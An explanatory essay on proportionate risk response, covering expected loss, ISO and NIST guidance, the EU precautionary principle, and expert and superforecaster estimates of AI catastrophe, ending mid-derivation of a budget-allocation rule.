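# Proportionate response to risk: matching attention and resources to probability and stakes

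## What a proportionate response to risk is

A response to a risk is proportionate when the reduction in harm justifies its size, kind and cost. Governments, companies and individuals face more possible harms than they can fully deal with, so they need a way to decide how much worry, money and restriction each one deserves. Economists, decision theorists and psychologists have worked on this problem. People now also disagree about it in the case of artificial intelligence (AI), where the harms under discussion range from biased decisions in public services to human extinction.

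Two hazards with the same expected cost may not deserve the same response. In an invented example, a factory's machines cause about 100 minor injuries a year, at an average cost of $10,000 each. The factory also has a storage tank with a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding in any given year, and an explosion would cost $1 billion. The expected cost of each hazard is $1 million a year.

The injuries and the tank probably do not call for the same response. The manager can fit new guards and see from the injury count within a year or so whether they work. With the tank, a clean record is only weak evidence of safety. If the chance of an explosion is 1 in 1,000 a year, the probability of twenty years without one is 98%; if the chance is ten times higher, the probability is still 82%. The company might also go bankrupt before it had paid for the damage, leaving the neighbours with part of the loss.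 So the injuries call for steady trial and error, while the tank calls for inspections, pressure gauges and an empty strip of land between it and the nearest houses.

The right amount to spend on each hazard may differ too. Suppose the manager has $200,000 a year to spend. Machine guards at that price halve the injuries and avert $500,000 of expected loss. A relief valve at the same price that cuts the chance of an explosion to 1 in 10,000 averts $900,000, so it is the better purchase. If the valve only cuts the chance to 9 in 10,000, it averts $100,000, which is less than it costs. The two hazards have the same expected loss, but the same money can remove very different shares of it, so dividing a budget in proportion to expected loss is not generally best.

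Arguments about AI involve a similar pair of risks. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) tentatively placed several AI risks on one matrix of likelihood and impact. It rated bias and discrimination as extremely likely but lower in impact than extinction, and a runaway AI that wipes out humanity as unlikely but very high in impact. Nobody has shown that the two expected losses are equal. A public statement had just called extinction risk from AI a global priority, and critics had answered that such warnings drew attention away from harms already under way. Sætra and Danaher replied that professional risk managers routinely handle immediate and long-term risks at once. A chemical company, for example, has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for long-term threats to its whole way of operating.

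### Risk, probability, severity and expected loss

A risk is a possible harm, and two quantities describe it. Its probability is the chance that the harm occurs within some stated period. (The period matters: a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year amounts to about 9.5% over a century.) Its severity is how bad the harm would be if it did occur. Expected loss combines them. Where a harm could come in several sizes, one multiplies each size by its probability and adds up the results:

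expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

Suppose the factory's tank has a 0.2% yearly chance of a fire costing $100 million and a 0.08% yearly chance of an explosion costing $1 billion. The fire adds $200,000 to the expected yearly loss and the explosion adds $800,000, so the total is again $1 million.

Official definitions of risk are similar to expected loss but don't match it exactly. ISO 31000, the risk-management guidelines of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good surprises as well as bad ones. *Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of the AI guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), comes closer to expected loss, describing risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Neither body requires numbers. ISO uses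 "likelihood" for any chance of something happening, whether measured or judged, and whether expressed in words or figures.

A single figure for expected loss requires a common unit, which injuries, money and lost rights do not naturally share, though organisations keep trying to supply one. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) introduces draft guidance on expressing technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can divide resources among different types of risk. The guidance covers fields from privacy and supply chains to "super intelligence".

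Sætra and Danaher take seriously a deeper objection, that choosing which risks to put on a risk matrix is already a political act because it favours some people's concerns over others'. On this view, there is no neutral measure of risk to which a response could be proportionate. The objection has some force when people treat a matrix as settling an argument, but less when they use it to find out where they disagree. Someone who thinks extinction gets too much attention can say whether they think its estimated probability is too high, or whether attention is so scarce that nearer harms get too little, and both claims are open to evidence.

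### The forms a response takes

People can respond to a risk by giving it attention, which means the time of officials, managers, researchers and the press. They can pay for research into how likely the harm is and what would prevent it. They can watch for signs that the danger is growing. They can spend money on protection, such as the factory's relief valve, or on insurance. They can also restrict or ban the activity that creates the risk.

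Risk managers sort responses by what happens to the risk. Sætra and Danaher list the standard four: tolerate it, treat it, transfer it to someone else, or terminate the activity. They add that transfer is useful to a corporation but isn't available to society as a whole. ISO's list is longer and includes changing the likelihood, changing the consequences and "retaining the risk by informed decision".

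The forms of response do not have to be scaled up together, because they have different benefits and drawbacks. Research and monitoring provide information, usually at modest cost, and whoever funds them can stop at any time. A ban provides safety but eliminates whatever benefits the activity would have brought.

A risk can be worth studying even when it does not yet justify a ban. Suppose a product brings $20 million a year in benefits, and scientists think there is a one in five chance that it is hazardous. If it is, it has a 5% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm; otherwise it is harmless. The overall probability of the harm is then 1% a year and the expected annual loss is $10 million, so a ban would give up $20 million in benefits to avoid $10 million in expected harm. Now suppose a quick $1 million study would settle whether the product is hazardous. If it found no hazard,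 the product would stay on the market. If it found one, the expected annual loss would be $50 million, and a ban would save $30 million a year more than it cost. A one in five chance of gaining $30 million is worth $6 million, six times the price of the study.

That study is valuable only because it might lead to a ban. If the government would never restrict the product whatever the scientists found, the $1 million is wasted. So one can scale the forms of response separately, but they are not independent. By contrast, a pigment that everyone knows is toxic, and that has a cheap substitute, merits a ban and hardly any research.

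The European Commission took a similar position on decisions under scientific uncertainty. According to its *Commission adopts Communication on Precautionary Principle* (2000), a summary of a policy paper from that year, the right response is sometimes not to act, or at least not to pass a binding measure. The responses it describes range from binding law to a research project or a recommendation.

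### Dismissal and panic

A response to risk can be disproportionate through dismissal or panic. Dismissal is giving a risk less attention or fewer resources than the evidence warrants, without an argument that its probability or stakes are low. Panic is a response that comes from fear and is out of line with the evidence. It includes both overreaction, which is too much action or the wrong action, and paralysis, in which frightened people do nothing useful.

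Both definitions depend on how conduct compares with the evidence, and neither rules out a conclusion in itself. An engineer who inspects the tank and gives reasons for putting the chance of an explosion at one in a million is not dismissing the risk. The engineer may be wrong, but other people can check the reasons. An owner who refuses to consider the question because the tank has stood for twenty years is dismissing the risk, since twenty years without an explosion were likely whether or not the risk is serious. Some cases are borderline, such as a flimsy argument made mainly to end the discussion.

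Drastic measures can be proportionate. NIST advises developers to safely stop work on an AI system when catastrophic risks are present or severe harms are occurring, until they can manage the risks sufficiently. The European Commission accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response. At the other extreme, ISO lists "do nothing further" among the legitimate results of evaluating a risk.

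Sætra and Danaher draw on a 1989 article to describe a related pair of traps in thinking about existential risks, which are those that threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People may fail to perceive real risks, or may imagine ones that don't exist. Both are mistakes of belief, but people can also respond badly to a risk they have judged correctly. For example, a minister can accept that a disaster has a 5% chance of happening and still do nothing about it, and people who rightly believe a theatre is on fire can still die in a crush at the door.

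The outcome alone does not show whether people dismissed a risk or overreacted to it. An engineer may have inspected the tank carefully the year before it exploded, and people may have had good reason to prepare for an epidemic that faded away. Similarly, NIST warns that being unable to measure an AI system's risks does not mean they are high or low. A response can also be disproportionate for reasons other than fear or neglect. The European Commission, for example, worried that governments would use precaution as a cover for protecting their own industries from foreign competition.

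### Where proportionality is already a rule

Under ISO 31000, an organisation sets its criteria early, including how much risk it may take and of what type. It then compares each risk with those criteria and chooses among treatments by balancing their benefits against their costs and disadvantages. In ISO's principles, "proportionate" describes the fit between the risk-management process and the organisation's circumstances. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) says that the standard advises allocating effort in proportion to expected harm, but the standard contains no such instruction. The example of the factory's two valves suggests that it would be bad advice. ISO 31000 is only guidance, and ISO does not offer certification against it (ISO, 2018). An ISO committee is reviewing a draft of the third edition.

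NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which is voluntary and which the agency is now revising, comes closer to tying resources to risk. NIST advises setting priorities for policies and resources by each AI system's assessed level of risk and potential impact, and warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can waste scarce resources. The framework's detailed tables list available resources and methods, alongside impact and likelihood, as factors in setting priorities. A grave risk that nobody yet knows how to reduce may therefore get less treatment than a smaller one with a known remedy, though the grave risk may deserve more research. NIST does not specify how much risk is tolerable.

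ISO and NIST thus leave each organisation to decide which risks are acceptable. This works well enough when the organisation bears its own losses, but less well when outsiders bear them, because a company can follow every step of ISO 31000 and still accept such a risk on its own criteria. With AI, the losses would often fall on outsiders. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts, who judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI's risks, and the developers of general-purpose AI, together with governments and other governance bodies, the most responsible for dealing with them.

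The European Commission's paper of 2000 puts that line in public hands. It concerns the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities may act against a possible serious harm before science has established it. EPRS, the European Parliament's research service, reported that the principle has no universally accepted definition and that some people regard it as a dangerous brake on progress. The Commission's version is a restrained one. A scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, comes first, and any measure that follows has to pass six tests:

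- It is proportional to the chosen level of protection. Risk can rarely be reduced to zero, and a total ban will not always be proportional.
- It does not discriminate: comparable situations get the same treatment unless there are objective grounds for a difference.
- It is consistent with measures already in force in similar areas where the science is complete.
- It rests on an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, in the short and the long term.
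- It is open to review as new scientific data arrive.
- It can assign someone the job of producing the missing evidence.

The proportionality test judges a measure against the level of protection that society has chosen, not against the expected loss. The Commission calls the choice of that level an "eminently political" judgement. In a very cautious society, a measure could pass this test even if it cost far more than the harm it averts. The examination of costs and benefits is meant to catch such cases but does so only partly, because it covers public acceptability as well as money, and because the case law of the EU's Court of Justice gives the protection of health precedence over economic considerations.

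The test about evidence can shift a lot of work from one party to another. In Europe, consumers must usually show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*. Under a precautionary measure, the authorities may instead ask the producer or importer to prove that the product is not dangerous, but they decide this case by case.

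### Estimate, allocate, watch, revise

Whatever measure they use, people who want to respond to a risk proportionately have to estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and say how unsure they are. They then have to allocate attention, money and restrictions according to what each would achieve. They also have to watch for signs that the estimate was wrong or the danger has changed, and scale the response up or down accordingly.

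Skipping a step undermines the others. Without an estimate, money goes to the risk that people talk about most. An estimate that nobody revisits goes out of date, and this happens quickly with AI. NIST notes that some risks are latent early in a system's life and grow as the system adapts. It also wants organisations to track risks they cannot yet measure and to have procedures ready for unforeseen ones. ISO describes the process as iterative, although diagrams often show it as a sequence, and calls for continued review even of a risk that has no treatment.

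Revision is the easiest step to promise and put off. Under the Commission's guidelines, a precautionary measure has no fixed end date and stays in place as long as the science is incomplete and the risk remains too high to impose on society. On its own, this rule would let a temporary ban last forever simply because nobody had looked into the matter again. World Trade Organization rules on food safety and on animal and plant health address this by requiring a government that restricts a product on insufficient evidence to seek the missing information and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

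## Estimating how likely and how bad a harm would be

There is usually the least evidence about the worst possible harms. A factory manager can estimate the risk of injury by counting past injuries, but human extinction has never happened. To estimate the probability of such an event, people look for similar cases, break the event into steps, run forecasting contests, or question a panel of experts using a fixed procedure. They also have to put deaths, money and lost freedoms on a common scale, and the choice of scale can change the expected loss as much as the probability does.

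### Base rates and chains of conditions

A base rate is the frequency of an event among similar cases, which forecasters call the reference class. Suppose inspectors followed 4,000 storage tanks for ten years, or about 40,000 tank-years, and saw 40 explosions. The base rate is then about 1 in 1,000 a year. If tanks more than thirty years old account for 8,000 of those tank-years and 24 of the explosions, the rate for old tanks is 3 in 1,000. A manager with an old tank should probably use the higher figure, though someone else might group the tanks by contents or climate and get a different rate.

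If an event has never happened, the record gives only a loose upper limit on its probability. The factory has gone twenty years without the event, which rules out only a yearly probability above about 14%, at the customary 95% confidence level.

Asteroid impacts are a rare case in which scientists can extrapolate from observed events to a catastrophe that no human has witnessed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how frequency varies with size and extend the pattern to large ones. They can then use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide.

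AI has no equivalent. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that AI has caused too few deaths to give a good trend line. Any line would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe present systems, not the future ones people worry about. Narayanan and Kapoor reject all the reference classes others have proposed, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, because none bears on whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

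That seems right for extinction, but some nearer harms have a record. The FBI counted nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, asked AI experts to project the figure for 2031. The median expert expected $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Someone could still dispute these numbers, but the disagreement would be over a factor of about two.

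Where no record exists, a forecaster can split the event into conditions that must all hold and estimate each one. The probability of the whole chain is the product

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for AI systems that seek power against their designers' wishes. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists the first four conditions, with Carlsmith's probabilities that each would hold by 2070:

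- 65% that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems capable of advanced planning and strategy;
- 80% that people have strong incentives to build and deploy them;
- 40% that it is much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive to deploy;
- 65% that some deployed systems do seek power in such ways and cause very large harm, say more than $1 trillion of damage.

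The product of the four probabilities is about 13.5%. Carlsmith's estimate for an outright existential catastrophe was lower, about 5%. Splitting an estimate into conditions lets readers find the one they disagree with. A reader who accepts the other figures but puts the third condition at 10% gets 3.4% for all four together.

Multiplying the probabilities in a chain of steps can give an estimate that is too low or too high. The estimate leaves out any route to disaster that the forecaster did not think of, which makes it too low. It is also too low if the forecaster treats the steps as independent when earlier steps make later ones more likely. For example, two conditions that each have a 50% chance and always occur together have a joint probability of 50%, not 25%. The estimate can be too high because a long story with vivid steps can feel more likely than it is, and the forecaster may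 then overestimate the probability of each step.

The links are themselves uncertain, sometimes by a factor of a hundred. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that averages are misleading in such cases. Bates's best estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a human can) is 1.6%, and Bates thinks it more likely than not that we live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Even if so, the expected loss may still be large, because it depends on the average over the possible worlds. The same was true of the suspect product in the previous section, which was probably harmless. A wide spread does show that it would be valuable to find out which world we are in.

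### Forecasting tournaments

Another approach is to find people who forecast well. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) describes a four-year forecasting contest on political and economic questions, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2011. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered with a group of volunteers, who beat the competition, including the intelligence agency's own analysts. Tetlock and Mellers had put the best 2% of their forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, in teams.

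From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants estimated the risk of human extinction. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made their own forecasts and then discussed them within groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged groups of the two types, and participants debated and revised their forecasts again.

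Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for the distant questions, rewarding participants for predicting what other participants would forecast. The idea is that careful people will converge on the truth, so anyone trying to match them should look for it too. The institute also gave prizes for good written arguments.

Hadshar reports these median forecasts for AI:

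| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Opinions also varied within each group. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

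Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of argument. They find this hard to reconcile with people patiently weighing evidence, and easier to reconcile with people seeking confirmation when the prospect of an embarrassing result is remote. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

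*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had an answer by 2025. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an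 average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

These results don't show that the experts are right about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, because both were also far too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change. The institute found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views of any long-run risk.

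Reciprocal scores, which measure how well participants predicted others' forecasts, are weak evidence in the other direction. Participants with higher scores tended to give lower risks. Among the AI experts, the top fifth gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the whole group, but that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters' higher scores also came from predicting one another's forecasts, which may only reflect that many of them have discussed these questions together for years.

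The surprise about AI progress is relevant to the superforecasters' estimates in a narrower way. In a survey after the tournament, respondents gave a median 0.225% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, they gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100. So superforecasters who were sceptical mainly because AGI seemed far off now have a reason, by their own estimates, to move some way towards the higher figure, while those who were sceptical because killing everyone is hard do not.

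In the institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), experts give separate forecasts for different speeds of AI progress. In the May and June 2026 wave, they estimated the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity. If progress is slow, the median estimates were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress by 2030 is rapid, so that AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, they were 1%, 5% and 10%. Much of the disagreement about AI risk may therefore be about how soon AI becomes that capable, which people can check within a few years.

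All these numbers depend on how one asks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, warns that its respondents have no known skill at forecasting in general. It also cites an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by nearly a factor of a million, with much lower answers when the question came with examples of unlikely events and their odds. Specialists can also misreport the answers they collect. In *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute first reported one result as a plain probability, although it had asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge events. It corrected the report after critics pointed this out.

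### The Delphi study of 2026

Tournament questions have mostly covered AI as a single danger, but someone choosing between work on cyberattacks and work on discrimination needs estimates for each. The study by Saeri and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, provides estimates for 24 risks.

In the Delphi method, researchers put the same questions to experts several times. Between rounds, the experts see the group's anonymous answers and reasons and can revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for people to defer to whoever has the highest status. Repeating the questions clears up disagreements that arise only because experts read a definition differently.

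The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. For each risk, under each of two scenarios, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the five years to September 2030. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. The scenarios were "business as usual", in which governments and companies continue their existing practices and add no further measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

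Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks a chance of more than 10% of catastrophic harm. These are the five with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Catastrophic harm, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
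| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

Saeri and colleagues say that many frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. They also say that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% line. These caveats weaken the comparison considerably, because a regulator who applies an intolerability limit normally bases the probability on failure rates or accident records.

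The experts know about AI risks but have no track record as forecasters. Some nominated themselves, and 79% lived in Europe or North America. Each rated only the risks they claimed to know about, which may be the ones that worry them most, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies. The researchers also didn't ask which mitigations would work or what they would cost. The drop from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities is therefore a guess about the effect of unspecified policies.

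It is also tempting to add the risks up. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85,

or 85% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues say that readers should not infer this, since they did not ask for a joint probability and catastrophes are likely to be correlated. The categories overlap as well. If an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon, the resulting deaths could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. A race between developers might be the cause of the same disaster. In the extreme case, where every catastrophe on the list is the same event under different headings, the chance of at least one is just the largest single figure, 21.5%. The panel's numbers are compatible with anything from there upwards.

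The LEAP forecasts suggest the low end of the range, or lower. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI will drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public said 35%. Experts gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Together these forecasts imply a roughly 16% chance by 2031 of a harm that could be as small as 50 deaths.

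That figure is hard to reconcile with a 21% chance of a million deaths from weapons and cyberattacks alone. Part of the difference comes from the definitions, because the Delphi panel could count gradual and intangible harms that no one would call an event. The rest may come from who was asked and how. The 2022 tournament used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, about 800 million deaths, and its AI experts put the chance by 2030 at 0.35%.

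### Putting deaths, money and freedoms on one scale

The Delphi scale puts a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion at the same level of harm. Economists can check whether that is reasonable by using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one death averted. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. Economists infer these amounts from the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs, what buyers pay for safer products, and surveys. The result measures how people trade money against small risks to themselves, not the worth of any particular person.

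At $10 million a life, which is in the range that US agencies use, a million deaths come to $10 trillion, a hundred times the $100 billion that the scale lists beside them. At the next level down, "severe" harm starts at about 100 deaths or $100 million. Those deaths come to $1 billion, which is ten times the financial figure. An expert who pictured financial losses and an expert who pictured deaths could both have written "20% catastrophic", the first meaning an expected loss of $20 billion and the second $2 trillion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their anchors may not be equivalent, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

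The value of a statistical life also has limits, which matter most for the largest risks. A million deaths spread at random over 8 billion people would give each person a 1 in 8,000 risk, which is still the sort of risk that people accept or pay to avoid, but extinction is far outside that range. Multiplying 8 billion lives by $10 million gives $80 quadrillion, about 700 years of the world's present output, which nobody could pay. Similarly, someone who pays $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death cannot pay $5 million to remove a 1 in 2 risk. The method also counts deaths individually, so it misses the further harm to survivors if losing a tenth of the population closed hospitals and broke supply chains. And because willingness to pay rises with income, the method, taken literally, counts deaths in poor countries for less. Analysts can avoid this by using one figure for everybody, which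 is a moral choice and probably a good one.

For very large risks, counting expected deaths may be clearer than measuring harm in money. The superforecasters put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, which amounts to about 30 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. The AI experts' estimate of 3% amounts to 240 million.

Irreversible harm needs separate treatment because it keeps accumulating. Economists usually discount future losses, counting a dollar lost next year as slightly less than a dollar lost today. At a discount rate of 3% a year, damage that costs $1 billion a year has a present value of about $4.6 billion if people can repair it after five years, and about $33 billion if it lasts forever. Even this understates the difference, because people can't act on what they learn after an irreversible loss. If there is a fair chance that scientists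 will soon discover how valuable a wetland is, it can be worth paying something now to leave it undrained until they know.

Discounting becomes contentious when the losses are lives. At 3%, a death a hundred years from now counts for about a nineteenth of a death today. The usual reason for discounting money is that later generations will probably be richer, so a dollar will matter less to them. This reason does not extend to lives, which matter no less to people who are richer. Many philosophers and some economists therefore reject any discount on lives themselves, except to allow for the chance that the future people never exist.

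How bad extinction would be also depends on whether it counts as a loss that future people would never be born. If it does, extinction is far worse than a disaster that kills 99% of humanity and lets the survivors rebuild; otherwise, the two are much closer. No survey of experts can settle this, but an analyst can report the total both with and without future people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that counting all potential lives makes extinction so bad that preventing it must always come first, however unlikely it is. But the expected deaths above include only people alive today, so an analyst can take extinction from AI seriously without deciding whether to count future people.

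Some harms have no natural unit. Saeri and colleagues covered ten areas of harm, including privacy, civil rights and democratic norms, and described each level of severity in words, such as "authoritarian takeover" for the level below catastrophic. They concede that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify. They had no column for harm to animals or AI systems, so they warn against reading the low scores for AI welfare as a judgement that it is unimportant. An organisation with fewer risks to compare could avoid part of the problem by reporting deaths, financial losses and rights violations separately and leaving the trade-off to whoever is accountable for the decision.

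### Whether the probabilities can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that probabilities of existential catastrophe from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. In their view, a forecaster can persuade a sceptic with past cases, a well-tested theory or a personal track record. Extinction by AI has no past cases, and no theory of it is as well tested as the physics of asteroids. They also argue that a track record is not enough to persuade a sceptic when the forecast is about a very rare event.

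Standard accuracy scores are very slow to detect exaggerated estimates of rare risks. One imaginary forecaster always gives the true probability of an event. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million, and so badly exaggerates the danger of rare disasters. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with the logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score. The errors occur only in the 1% of cases where the truth is below 1%, and each one barely worsens the forecaster's score. But the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to choose the high end of their range.

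Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts of extinction from AI are also biased upward because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They deliberately leave aside reasons forecasters might guess too low. They say that those who want to restrict people's freedom have to justify their numbers, because a liberal state should not impose burdens on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

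Much of this is persuasive, especially the point about track records. The tournament results later confirmed that short-run accuracy does not indicate who is right about long-run risk. But Narayanan and Kapoor also advised readers to give more weight to superforecasters than to AI experts, arguing that specialists tend to forecast worse, and that has not held up for AI progress.

Molly Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, replied that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, since calling a risk "negligible" is a vague forecast. Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, also values numbers because they show how a forecast changes over time. The site's users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were publishing confident articles on both sides.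 Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good example of what forecasting can do, but unlike with AI, the question was about the near future and Russian troops were in plain view.

Hickman more usefully suggests asking what level of risk a policymaker would find unacceptable. A decision often doesn't require an exact probability, only knowing which side of a threshold it falls on. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 billion and would entirely prevent a loss of $1 trillion. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 0.5%, the cost divided by the loss. The tournament's superforecasters and AI experts gave 2.13% and 12% for a catastrophe from AI by 2100, so by their own estimates both groups should buy a safeguard with that threshold, despite their disagreement. If the safeguard costs $50 billion, the threshold is 5% and only the AI experts should buy it. At $300 billion, the threshold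 is 30% and neither group should.

The tournament offers some evidence that real choices can work this way. Hadshar reports that the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid existential risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, though their estimates of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight.

A threshold does not help when reasonable estimates range from far below it to far above it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) proposes a way to show how wide the range is. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Lohn imagines that you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. From those three, you might put the probability of rolling a star at one in three. But the unseen sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the probability could be as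 low as one in six or as high as four in six. Lohn calls the lower figure belief, which is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the higher figure plausibility, which is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them is ignorance.

An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe may have strong evidence, a quarter of it for and three quarters against, or may have very little evidence that divides in the same proportions. Lohn wants policymakers to ask separately how strong the evidence is on each side. He expects the unknowns about AI to outweigh the evidence for some time, so the answers will seldom settle a choice by themselves. But an official could tell from them, and not from a single percentage, whether to pay for research before deciding.

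Uncertainty also counts against confident claims that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Hickman fairly asks by how much, since their claim is also a forecast about an unprecedented situation. A government needs to know how much a measure would change the probability, and almost nobody has estimated this for specific measures. The Delphi study's two scenarios are a first attempt, but the study does not define the mitigations.

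Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act, so the disagreement is narrower than it first looks. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they make reducing uncertainty a policy goal and favour resilience as the main protection against catastrophe. Even a low probability of catastrophe would justify such measures, so most forecasters in the tournament could accept them. A long halt to AI development would require a high probability, possibly within the range over which the forecasters disagree, so that decision would depend heavily on the quality of the estimates.

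## Dividing a limited budget among risks

A government can use a cost threshold to decide whether a single safeguard is worth buying. Most governments, companies and charities face a harder choice because they can't afford every worthwhile safeguard. Economists advise them to spend each additional dollar where its marginal return, the expected loss it would avert, is highest.

### The marginal rule

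Let L₁(x₁) be the expected loss that remains from risk 1 after a planner spends x₁ on it, and likewise for the other risks. With a budget of B, the planner wants to

minimise L₁(x₁) + L₂(x₂) + … subject to x₁ + x₂ + … = B.

If the next dollar would avert more loss on risk 1 than on risk 2, the planner can lower the total by moving a dollar from risk 2 to risk 1. Returns usually diminish, so each such move narrows the gap. No further move helps once the marginal returns are equal:

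−L₁′(x₁) = −L₂′(x₂) = λ,

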